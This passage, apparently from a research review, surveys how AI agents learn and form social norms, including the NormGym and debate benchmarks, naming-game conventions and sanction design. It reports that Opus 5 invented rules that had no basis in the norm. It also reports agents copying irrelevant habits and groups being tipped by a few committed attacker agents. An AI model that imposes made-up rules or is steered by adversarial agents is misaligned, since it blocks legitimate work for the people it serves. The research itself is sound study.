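Even an agent that avoids these mistakes can confuse what people usually do with what they have to do. Suppose a newcomer to the market starts with a 0.10 probability that a norm requires sellers to use a particular courier, then sees five sellers use it. The newcomer assumes that sellers would use that courier 95 per cent of the time under such a norm. If it also assumes that sellers without a norm choose at random among three couriers, the probability rises to 0.95. But if this courier is the cheapest and 90 per cent of sellers would use it anyway, the probability rises only to 0.13. To infer a norm, the agent therefore needs a good estimate of what the others would do without it, which depends on what they want.

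*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead counts a behaviour as normative when the group conventionally approves of it or disapproves of the alternative, however common the behaviour is. By this test, using the courier is not a norm if no one objects when a seller switches. A follow-up, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), adds that everyone who sees or hears about a sanction, not just its target, learns from it what is normative. However, the test is hard to apply where compliance is nearly perfect, because there are almost no violations to sanction.

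People, too, judge a behaviour as more moral when it is more common, as Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* reports that the effect depends on how many different individuals do it and is clearest for neutral acts. A habit might therefore become a norm because enough sellers share it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in language models in *Reading the Room*, where newcomers built on these models copy other agents' personal quirks along with the enforced rule, even when copying is costly.

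Sanctions are also imperfect evidence, because what they indicate about a norm depends on who applies them. In *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025), 358 people read stories about invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punishes it harshly, mildly or not at all. If the story described the authority as caring about justice, readers took punishment as a sign that the act was wrong, and harsh punishment as a stronger sign. If it described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice, they learned much less about the act. Readers who already thought the act was harmless concluded that an authority who punished it was biased. A Bayesian model that updates beliefs about the act and the punisher together predicted these patterns.

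Cranefield and colleagues' formula uses the same q for everyone, so it doesn't account for agents that sanction more readily than others. Suppose the robot that applied the sanction in the warehouse complains about one robot in three, whatever they do. Then q is 1/3 for that robot, and the likelihood ratio is 2.2 instead of 60. The sanction raises the belief in the norm from 0.22 to only 0.38, instead of 0.94. Cranefield and colleagues suggest adding a model of trust, so the agent would have to judge how reliable other agents are in order to learn their norms.

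### Norms that no one listed in advance

All these learners choose from a list of candidate norms that a designer wrote. If "do not reopen a settled price" is not on the list, the camera buyer cannot learn it, however much evidence it sees.

Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. Their program starts with a random norm and repeatedly rewrites part of it, tending to keep changes that explain the observations better. The grammar gives shorter norms a higher prior probability, so the program favours the shorter of two norms that explain the observations equally well. This helps with redundant norms, one of the problems with the mean-field approximation.

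In the test, a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks between three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, although square blocks could also go in zone 3. The program gave the highest probability to this norm or an equivalent one when the robot disregarded it at most 25 per cent of the time. Above that rate, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation. Separate runs of the search did not settle on the same overall distribution, so the program was better at finding a likely norm than at estimating how probable that norm was.

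Someone still has to write the grammar, and a grammar for moving blocks cannot express a rule about haggling. Language models could supply more varied hypotheses. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using one to provide the prior over norms, and *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a system called ROTE that does something similar for behaviour in general. In ROTE, a language model writes short Python programs that might explain what another agent is doing, and Bayesian inference weighs each program by how well it predicts the agent's actions. These programs mix the agent's conventions with its habits, so ROTE can predict what a seller will do without distinguishing what the market requires from what the seller prefers.

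This division of labour uses explicit probabilities to weigh the evidence. That seems sensible for now, because language models weigh evidence poorly by themselves, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that the models learn little from seeing other agents comply or receive sanctions.

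## How well language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms

A language model is trained on so much text about queuing, holding doors and attending dinner parties that it can usually behave well in these situations without watching anyone. This knowledge helps the camera buyer less, because its market's habits may not appear in any text. It has to notice that sellers stop answering some buyers, infer that reopening a price is the cause, and avoid doing so from then on. Normative competence is the ability to infer a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions and to act on them, and a model can lack it despite knowing a lot about manners.

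The norm stories of Chowdhury and colleagues, from March 2026, tested only knowledge of familiar norms. The five models averaged 95 per cent on the written versions and 84 per cent on the comic strips. The hardest stories involved a metanorm, a rule that requires people to punish violations. In these, a bystander scolds someone for littering and then scolds the onlookers who did nothing. Median accuracy was 75 per cent on these stories and 96 per cent on ordinary violations. A newcomer with this weakness could misread a sanction, mistaking a scolded onlooker for a litterer.

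*NormAct* (2026) tests models' actions instead of their answers. A model plans an ordinary errand in a simulated scene, and the testers check whether it uses the crosswalk or asks permission without being told to. But the model could still have learned these norms in training.

Testers measure learning with arbitrary rules that no model could have read about. Human groups also have many arbitrary rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls them "silly rules", as opposed to important rules, which directly affect people's welfare. Its simulations suggest that silly rules make groups more robust, probably because everyday, low-stakes cases show members whether the group enforces its rules at all. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a similar benefit for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

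Arbitrary rules also remove a clue that a real newcomer would have, which is the purpose a norm serves. The norm against reopening a price saves sellers time, so a model that knows about markets would give it a higher prior probability and suspect it early. Scores on arbitrary rules therefore probably understate how well a model would learn norms that serve a purpose. They are also little help in judging the risk that a model will carry a custom from one setting into another where it does not apply.

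### A newcomer in the café

NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, puts a newcomer into a grid world with six to ten agents. In the café layout, the newcomer has to order at the counter or take a seat, and then leave. It can make any move that the walls allow, including moves that a hidden norm forbids, but a red cross that everyone can see then marks the violator for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, 5 for each collision and 0.1 for each step, so a single violation cancels the reward for both goals.

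The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. At each step the model moves in one of four directions or waits, and records its current guess at the norm and its confidence in it. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and run six test episodes, three in the café and three in a layout the model has not seen, such as a bank or a library. They place the entrances and goals so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

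The 50 norms fall into four families. The table gives joint success in the café, in per cent.

| Family (number of norms) | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 |
| Procedure (11) | Never move on three turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Coordination (16) | Queue at the counter in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 88 |
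| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own seating area | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 67 |
| All (50) | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 88 |

The errands were easy enough that Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals, so most of its failures were norm violations. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, which suggests that it mainly had difficulty learning the norm rather than following it. Opus 5 still had a joint success rate of 51.3 per cent in unfamiliar layouts, so what it learned was not specific to the café.

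The differences between families are less certain because the model learned each norm only once, so each family score rests on 11 to 16 attempts. For the human figure, 50 people each tried two norms from a set of 25, about four people per norm. Li and colleagues kept the best performance on each norm to check that people can learn these norms in the time allowed. The figure therefore does not show that an average person would beat Opus 5.

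Joint success matters because an agent can avoid all violations by doing nothing. Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, the simpler of their two designs reached every goal in the café but had a joint success rate of 6.7 per cent. With penalties, it spent more than half its steps waiting and reached about a tenth of its goals, and its joint success rate rose only to 8 per cent.

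### Learning from their own mistakes

The stronger models improved their guesses quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though they kept breaking the norm and being punished for it. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after another agent broke it, and barely at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

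In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. It kept this rule for 56 steps, during which other agents made 173 such moves without punishment. It dropped the rule only when it received a sanction that the rule could not explain. The community in NormGym punishes every violation, so a Bayesian observer given this fact would have dropped the rule after the first unpunished move.

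The memory that Li and colleagues gave the models may explain part of this weakness. It lists everyone's positions over the last ten steps in text, but it records only the newcomer's own sanctions, including up to five older ones. Another agent's red cross appears only in the picture of the current step, so the model loses that information unless it mentions the cross in its reasoning or its guess. At any time, the ten-step record would have included about thirty of the contrary moves, but not whether anyone had punished them. A test with a full log of public sanctions would show how much of the weakness comes from the memory rather than the model.

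The models also invented rules. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules, of which 43 per cent had no basis in the norm and 29 per cent restated the task. In one case it correctly learned that the queue bends left, but added a prescribed exit route and several no-go areas. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner also invented rules. NormGym penalises invented rules only if they keep the newcomer from reaching a goal. In a market, such rules could stop an agent from making acceptable offers.

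Li and colleagues tested whether the models were just copying other agents. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model's score stayed perfect on six norms and fell on two, both of which banned using a particular door. In one of these two cases, it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban.

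### Training and newer models

Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families. Joint success rose most, from zero to seven of 51 episodes (13.7 per cent), when the model was trained both to choose a permitted action and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. Training on either task alone, or on picking the norm from a list, gave at most two successes.

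The model got much better at the exercises. Training on judgement alone raised its accuracy at judging other agents' moves from 53 to 80 per cent, but it had no joint successes in the full test. Even after the combined training, the model barely changed its guess when it saw what happened to other agents. These results are limited evidence about larger models, which start with far more ability.

Stronger models have appeared since. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead Epoch AI's capability index, although neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on real work tasks. Anthropic has also released Claude Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz (2026) considers it about as good as Fable 5.2 for most everyday purposes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Li and colleagues tested none of these models, and nobody seems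 to have published NormGym scores for them.

The nearest substitute is ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar environment, but without a community or sanctions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that it scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Newer models would therefore probably do better on NormGym, perhaps much better if they also had a fuller memory. Neither score shows whether they would learn more from sanctions on others.

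### A debate with a password

NormGym's red crosses are an unusually clear sanction. Wynn and colleagues used a vaguer one in *Reading the Room* (October 2026). Two experienced agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions and share their reasoning with a newcomer only if its last message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), answers more questions correctly when it sees their reasoning, so it gains from learning the norm. It mostly watches at first, then takes part increasingly often over 50 questions.

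The 48 norms concern the form of a message. Some require a smiley, exactly three paragraphs or fewer than 30 words. Others require invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of a message or "drendal" in place of "and".

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates stayed below 30 per cent accuracy on the questions and rarely followed the norm. Using a Claude Sonnet model instead hardly helped. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it is sent. They tried four designs, each using one of three language models. The rates below are the share of rounds in which the newcomer's message followed the norm.

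| Module | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match past conversations, without stating a rule | 61%, the highest average and the most consistent |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit | 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano, 6% with Qwen3 8B |
| Contrastive | Looks for differences between members' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones | Very uneven: with Qwen3 8B, 79% for a star symbol but 0% for a star emoji |
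| Theory of Mind | Tracks what each member seems to believe about the norm and what the newcomer still does not know | Good with symbols; 20% on a mixed set of six norms with Qwen3 8B, where Infer + Edit managed 2% |

When Wynn and colleagues extended the Theory of Mind module to estimate what the members thought of the newcomer, norm-following on those six norms rose only slightly, from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent. The extension required 40 per cent more calls to the language model after each debate.

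Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that agents need some dedicated structure for norms. Their comparison supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the agents received different hints. The memory-only newcomer had instructions to re-establish dialogue if others avoided discussion, with no mention of a norm. Three of the four modules had instructions saying that a hidden rule existed, and two of these also suggested looking for it in symbols, wording and formatting. Some of the improvement may come from these hints. A fairer baseline would give the same hints to an agent without a module.

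The rates also depend on both learning a norm and carrying it out. They averaged 61 per cent for norms that require one small insertion and 17 per cent for norms that require an exact number of words or paragraphs. A model may have learned that "true" has to appear exactly twice and still miscount. Other gaps are harder to explain. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of beginning messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but the norm of beginning them with "zorbax" only 2 per cent of the time, although the two rules differ only in that word.

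The rules that newcomers wrote down show that they copied other agents' quirks. In one debate the norm was to include a lightning symbol, and individual members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module identified the lightning symbol but listed all four as compulsory. To make copying a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words and gave members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Children copy pointless actions less when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, but the modules kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, both the newcomer's accuracy and its norm-following fell by more than half.

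Direct Edit copied irrelevant habits partly because it was instructed to match the patterns in past conversations. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules copied them somewhat less, but they did so even though their instructions directed them to the enforced norm. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored most of the irrelevant habits in NormGym, which may be because it is a stronger model or because the sanctions were clearer. Nobody has yet run the same models through both tests. The two teams also overlap, so the results are not fully independent.

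### Whether the tests look for the wrong thing

Anagnou and Salge, writing in November 2026, object to checking machines for human abilities, and cite Chowdhury and colleagues' stories as an example. Their argument also applies to NormGym and the debates, though they discuss neither. Researchers disagree about which abilities human norms depend on. Candidates include shared intentions, beliefs about other people's beliefs, and an inner motive to enforce rules. Under a definition that requires one of these, machine norms count as norms only where machines work as people do, and Anagnou and Salge think there may be little or no such overlap.

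They propose to study groups of agents from the outside, in three steps:

1. Check whether the agents' behaviour becomes more uniform.
2. Remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another. If the behaviour never depended on them, it is not a norm. Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same pool because there is no other water.
3. Run the group again under similar conditions. If every run ends the same way, the situation dictates the outcome. Firms in high-frequency trading, for example, always race towards the highest speed that technology allows.

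By this standard, some behaviour that looks social is not normative. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which language models gave up correct answers after several simulated participants had all given the same wrong one. The participants were lines in a prompt and could not react to anything the models did, so no community was maintaining the behaviour. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models inherited the tendency to conform from human writing.

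They also complain that experimenters usually tell the agents what to prioritize, as NormGym does with its 20-point penalty, so the experiments cannot show what models prioritize when instructions are vague. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" may also try to help the supplier's agent, with no instructions on how to weigh the two aims.

A defender of the tests can answer that NormGym's main score counts goals and violations, whatever process produced them. Reinforcement learners, which state no beliefs, took the same test. Anagnou and Salge themselves want researchers to measure actions, because a language model may apologise for a violation and then repeat it. They also want to discover which norms machines form among themselves, whereas the camera buyer's principal wants to know whether the buyer will follow the norms that sellers already enforce. A test for the principal can reasonably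 specify the stakes, since the principal and the market supply them in practice.

The objection is stronger against explanations of the scores. Li and colleagues grade the beliefs that models write down, and Wynn and colleagues take children's selective copying as a model of competence. Yet Direct Edit, which never states a rule, had the highest average in the debates. *I Know I Should* points out that even in people, it is unclear whether competence with norms comes from general learning or from a dedicated mechanism. A machine that reliably follows local norms but can't describe them would be good enough for most principals, though harder to audit.

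### What a real community would add

Both tests make sanctions easier to interpret than they are in most communities. In NormGym, sanctions are public and immediate and follow every violation. The refusals in the debates are less informative than a red cross, but they also arrive at once and have only one cause. If detection is certain, one unpunished act refutes a suspected norm. If the detection probability is 0.3, each unpunished act only multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.7, so it takes about seven to cut them to a tenth. In the camera market the sanction is also ambiguous, because a seller who has stopped answering may be offended, asleep or out of stock.

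The other agents in NormGym follow a script and do not adapt to the newcomer. They cannot explain a rule, make an exception for a beginner or disagree about what the rule is. The newcomer can only move or wait, so it cannot ask questions, which is one of the main advantages of a language model. The camera buyer could ask a seller whether the price is still negotiable, and an honest answer would tell it more than hours of observation.

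Finally, the norm doesn't change during a run. Real communities revise their norms, sometimes because newcomers keep breaking them. Neither test would detect an agent that learned a norm perfectly but kept following it long after everyone else had stopped.

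## How groups of agents form new norms and keep them

A group must have norms before an agent can learn them. Oldenburg and Tan's learning agents created a few by accident when they mistook one another's chance behaviour for rules. Groups can also converge on one option through repeated interactions, punish members who deviate, or work out which rule would be best for everyone.

### Converging on a convention

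Suppose the camera market is new, and its users have not settled whether a quoted price includes postage. Either reading would do, as long as both parties to a deal use the same one. If they do, the deal is worth 100 to each of them, and if they don't, the misunderstanding costs each of them 50. When a share x of the agents includes postage, an agent that also includes it expects

100x − 50(1 − x) = 150x − 50,

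while an agent that leaves it out expects 100 − 150x. Including postage is better whenever x is above one half. The market is therefore stable if everyone includes postage or if no one does. An even split is unstable, because any small majority gives the other agents a reason to join it.

No agent can see x, the share of agents that include postage, but each can remember whom it has met. If every agent meets three others at random in each round, then adopts the reading that most of them used, the share goes from x to x³ + 3x²(1 − x). Starting at 60 per cent, it rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent, and passes 99 per cent in the sixth round. Starting at 40 per cent, it falls just as quickly. From an even split, which reading wins depends on chance.

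The rule works only if agents have some memory. If an agent simply kept its reading after a match and switched after a mismatch, two agents that disagreed would swap readings, and the number of agents holding each reading would never change.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play this kind of game, the "naming game", with the payoffs above. Two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters, and each could see the results of its last five meetings. The prompt did not mention a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by round 15, and the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed in about as many rounds.

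In the classic naming game, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the total number of meetings needed to reach consensus grows as N^(3/2) for N agents, so each agent would need about 2.9 times as many meetings in a group of 200 as in a group of 24. The language models probably avoided this slowdown because they chose from a short fixed list, whereas agents in the classic game invent their own names.

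The groups preferred some letters over others, although all were equally good. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this preference in a game with only the letters Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 had no significant preference in their first meeting, when they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. By the third meeting they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M in 85 per cent of cases, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q in only 45 per cent. Testing agents individually, before they have interacted, would miss this bias.

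Larger groups make the outcome more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible memory and used these records to simulate groups with little compute. Above a certain size, a group that could agree always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Given a choice between "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two, although single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences. In one case, groups of six or more chose the word that their members individually disliked. The conventions of a large market might therefore depend mostly on which language model is popular there, though every simulated group ran on a single model and a mixed market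 could behave differently.

### How large a group can agree

Agents that meet in pairs never see the overall majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed it to them. They gave one agent at a time a list of every other agent's current choice between two meaningless options, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option followed the formula

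P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The number β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports the first option, so that m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent joins the majority with probability 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, and the group drifts back towards an even split. The dividing line is β = 1.

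Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, especially in larger groups, because agents occasionally pick the less popular option and a larger group has more agents who might do so. The threshold is about half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to agree grows with the logarithm of the group size above this threshold but exponentially below it, so in practice a large group below the threshold never agrees.

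For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues combined the two effects to estimate how large a group can be and still agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. The limit rose steeply with a model's general ability, and all these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models can probably agree in much larger groups.

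Researchers have not settled why the majority force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the weakening to perception. A model can detect a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but has more difficulty detecting a narrow majority as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models' performance in simple counting tasks hardly changed with list length, and attributed the weakening to the social setting of the prompt. Giving the agents a tally instead of a list would help to decide between these explanations. If perception is the problem, a marketplace that published such tallies would also make it much easier for its users to agree.

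The experiment left out most of what makes real agreement hard. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) points out that there was no correct answer, no unequal information and no practical consequence.

### Overturning a convention

A few agents that never change their behaviour can shift a whole market. Suppose that all agents follow the majority of their last three partners and include postage, except for a fixed share c who always leave it out. The total share y that leaves it out settles where

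y = c + (1 − c)(3y² − 2y³).

This equation has a solution below 1 only if c is at most one ninth. With ten committed agents in a hundred, the new reading spreads to about 17 per cent of the market and stops, but with twelve it spreads until everyone has switched.

In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues found no single threshold for language models. In groups of 48 agents running on one model, one committed agent was enough to overturn the weaker of two conventions, while groups running on another model gave up their stronger convention only when 67 per cent of the agents were committed to the alternative. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents.

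The position of the committed agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which a few agents had many partners and about half had only four or five. The median tipping point was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions. In the camera market, the best-connected agents would be the large resellers. An attacker who controlled a few of them would only have to keep quoting prices the other way, without hacking anyone or sending a false message.

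Removing the attackers may not undo the change. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a follow-up that studied opinions instead of meaningless options, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept its new opinion on one question about gender. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they stayed, because the model's own preference was strong enough to bring the group back. Conventions such as the meaning of a price are closer to the gender case, since agents have little reason to prefer one reading. An operator that discovers an attack would therefore have to restore the old convention actively, for instance by announcing it.

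### Who pays for punishment

Convergence works for postage because no agent gains from a reading that its partners don't share. Ratings are different because leaving one takes a buyer some time and benefits only later buyers, so a self-interested buyer leaves none, however many others do. Sellers could refuse to deal with buyers who never leave ratings. But a seller who refuses loses a sale while the whole market benefits, so each seller would prefer that the others refuse.

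The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that a group should also punish those who fail to punish norm violators, a rule called a metanorm. Hollander and Wu (2011) observe in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* that many sanctions are themselves norms. Suppose that refusing a buyer who broke a norm lowers a seller's payoff by 2, and that other sellers notice leniency with probability 0.3 and punish it by lowering the lenient seller's payoff by 9. The expected loss from leniency is 2.7, so the seller does better to refuse.

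Someone also has to punish the lenient sellers, someone has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on. Whether the group can sustain this depends on how many of its members already comply. Suppose agents fail in their duty one time in ten at every level, and each sanction costs 2. The sanctions then cost 0.18 per trade at the first level, 0.018 at the second and 0.0018 at the third, or 0.2 over all levels. If agents fail half the time, the total is 1, five times as much. A metanorm is therefore better at maintaining an established norm than at starting a new one.

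Programmers can write a metanorm into a system. In an example by Yan and colleagues, an agent called Alice misses a deadline and incurs a fine. Another agent, Bob, must apply the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) notes that designers decide which agents bear the cost of punishing others. For example, an operator could compensate sellers for the sales they refuse. That would remove their reason to be lenient, but it would also pay them for false accusations.

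Sellers also have to agree on what to punish. A buyer refused by one seller in ten can go to the others, but is practically shut out once nine in ten refuse. Enforcement is therefore partly a coordination problem, which public sanctions help to solve. An agent that watches which acts draw sanctions can learn what to avoid and when others will join it in refusing. If a seller quietly stops answering a buyer, only that buyer learns from it.

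### Rules that serve no purpose

The 2018 and 2020 simulations described earlier found that harmless, arbitrary "silly rules" can help groups enforce important ones. The main argument for silly rules is that agents can learn from public sanctions only when someone breaks a rule, and serious violations may be rare.

Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a market punishes fraud, which occurs once in a hundred trades. It starts from the even-handed Beta(1, 1) used earlier. If it watches a hundred trades and sees the one fraud punished, its estimate of the enforcement rate is 2/3. Now suppose the market also requires every first message to open with a greeting, and that agents break this rule ten times in those hundred trades and others punish nine of the ten violations. The newcomer has then seen ten punishments in eleven violations, and its estimate rises to 11/13, or 0.85. In a lax market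 that punished only one of the eleven, the estimate would be 2/13, or 0.15. The greeting rule lets the newcomer tell a strict market from a lax one much sooner. It also gives agents that learn by trial and error more occasions to practise punishing.

The argument depends on a group that punishes missing greetings also punishing fraud. If sellers enforce greetings because doing so takes little effort, but ignore fraud because confronting a fraudster is risky, the newcomer will wrongly conclude that the market is safe.

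Silly rules also waste effort. If each punishment loses the punisher 2 and the offender 8, nine punishments per hundred trades add up to a loss of 90. If a victim loses 150 to each fraud, the greeting rule offsets the losses from punishment only if it prevents at least 60 per cent of the frauds.

A more serious objection is that punishment can hold almost any rule in place. Centre for Human Progress points out that the sanctions that sustain cooperation also enforce food taboos, clothing customs and sometimes harmful practices. Suppose the sellers in a market refuse to trade with newcomers, and shun any seller who does. Each seller would gain 5 from such a trade but lose 8 from being shunned, so the rule survives even if every seller wants it gone. A group that is good at enforcing arbitrary rules will also enforce this one well, unless its members can question whether a rule deserves enforcement.

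### Choosing a rule by reasoning

One such test is to ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Suppose a market has 200 cameras and 40 buyers, and a buyer can reserve cameras for free while it compares them. One buyer that reserves five leaves 195 for the others, so if it considers only its own effect, it has no reason to hold back. If all 40 buyers reserve five each, nothing is left to buy. The test therefore gives a buyer a reason not to reserve five, even before anyone else has done it. The result depends on how many buyers would want to do the same. If only ten would, 150 cameras remain for the other thirty, and the reservations do little harm.

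Philosophers call this reasoning universalising, and it can lead to a different choice from predicting what the others will do and choosing the best response. In the earlier example of two buyers and two identical cameras, a buyer expected 95 from choosing the second listing if it knew its rival would probably take the first. But if both buyers follow the rule "take the second listing", each can expect only 50, whereas a rule of choosing at random gives each of them 75, so universalising favours the random rule. An agent that universalises gives up the chance to exploit a good prediction, but it can reason this way even when it has no evidence about the others.

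The test's weakness is that its result depends on how the act is described, so an agent that can choose the description can justify almost anything. For example, "reserve five cameras" fails, but "reserve five cameras when buying for a school" passes because few buyers act for schools.

In agreement-based reasoning, an agent looks for a rule that everyone affected could accept. Philosophers call one form of this contractualism. Suppose a typical buyer would gain 10 units of utility from unlimited reservations and a typical seller would lose 8, while under a one-hour limit the buyer would gain 3 and the seller would lose 1. The total gain is 2 either way, so an agent that added up utilities would be indifferent. But the seller has a much stronger objection to unlimited reservations, so the one-hour limit is easier for everyone to accept. The result depends on who has a say, since sellers'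 agents could all accept a rule that keeps prices high but buyers could not.

For either method to produce a shared norm, agents that consider the same facts have to reach the same verdict. Tennant and colleagues tested four frontier models in 2026 and, according to Centre for Human Progress, found that the models changed a moral judgement in 0 to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. The zero means that the effect is not inevitable, but 22 per cent would be a serious problem for a group. If ten agents ran on a model with that rate, and each received the arguments in one of two orders at random, the chance that all ten received the same order would be about 0.2 per cent. They would therefore split in nearly every case where order matters, or more than a fifth of all cases. They could avoid this by agreeing on one order beforehand, but the verdict would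 then depend partly on whoever chose the order.

### Revising norms in force

A norm that suits a group when it starts may not suit it later. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a regulator that changes sanctions while the system is running. Their example is a ring road with two lanes, where cars that exceed 50 km/h pay 100 euros and cars that follow another by less than two metres pay 20. The city wants drivers to complete a lap quickly and wants few cars to come to a halt. The regulator works in a cycle:

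1. It records whether drivers obey each norm, how dense the traffic is, whether an obstacle blocks the road, and whether the city's aims are met.
2. From these records it learns a Bayesian network, a graph of the variables and the probabilities that link them. The network estimates how likely the city is to meet its aims when drivers obey or break each norm in each kind of traffic.
3. It combines this with an estimate of how much different drivers would pay to go faster or follow more closely.
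4. It raises or lowers the fines, and starts again.

The regulator does not assume that obeying a norm is good. Suppose it wants few cars to halt. In heavy traffic, this happens 70 per cent of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 40 per cent of the time when they break it, while in light traffic the figures are 80 and 90 per cent. The regulator should then enforce the limit strictly in heavy traffic and relax it in light traffic. Studying each norm separately could mislead the regulator, because drivers in dense traffic often obey the speed limit as a result of slowing down to follow another norm, keeping a safe distance.

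A higher fine does not always deter more people. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers would pay up to 50 euros to speed, 30 per cent would pay up to 150, and 10 per cent up to 400. A fine of 100 euros stops the first group. Raising it to 140 changes nothing, while raising it to 160 stops another 30 per cent of drivers. A regulator that knows these amounts can skip the fines that would make no difference. In a traffic simulator, Dell'Anna and colleagues found that their method quickly identified the best sanctions for several norms at once. However, they assumed that the regulator had an accurate estimate of drivers' preferences, which is hard to get in an open system.

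The regulator also has to decide how often to revise sanctions. If it meets an aim 70 per cent of the time, an estimate of that rate from 25 observations has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it could easily mistake luck for a 10-point improvement. With 400 observations the error falls to about 2 points, but collecting them keeps a bad fine in force 16 times as long. Revising quickly is even riskier when agents learn about enforcement from experience, as they do in the Parking World. Just after a change, they are still responding to the old sanctions, so a regulator that measures too soon will draw the wrong conclusion about the new ones.

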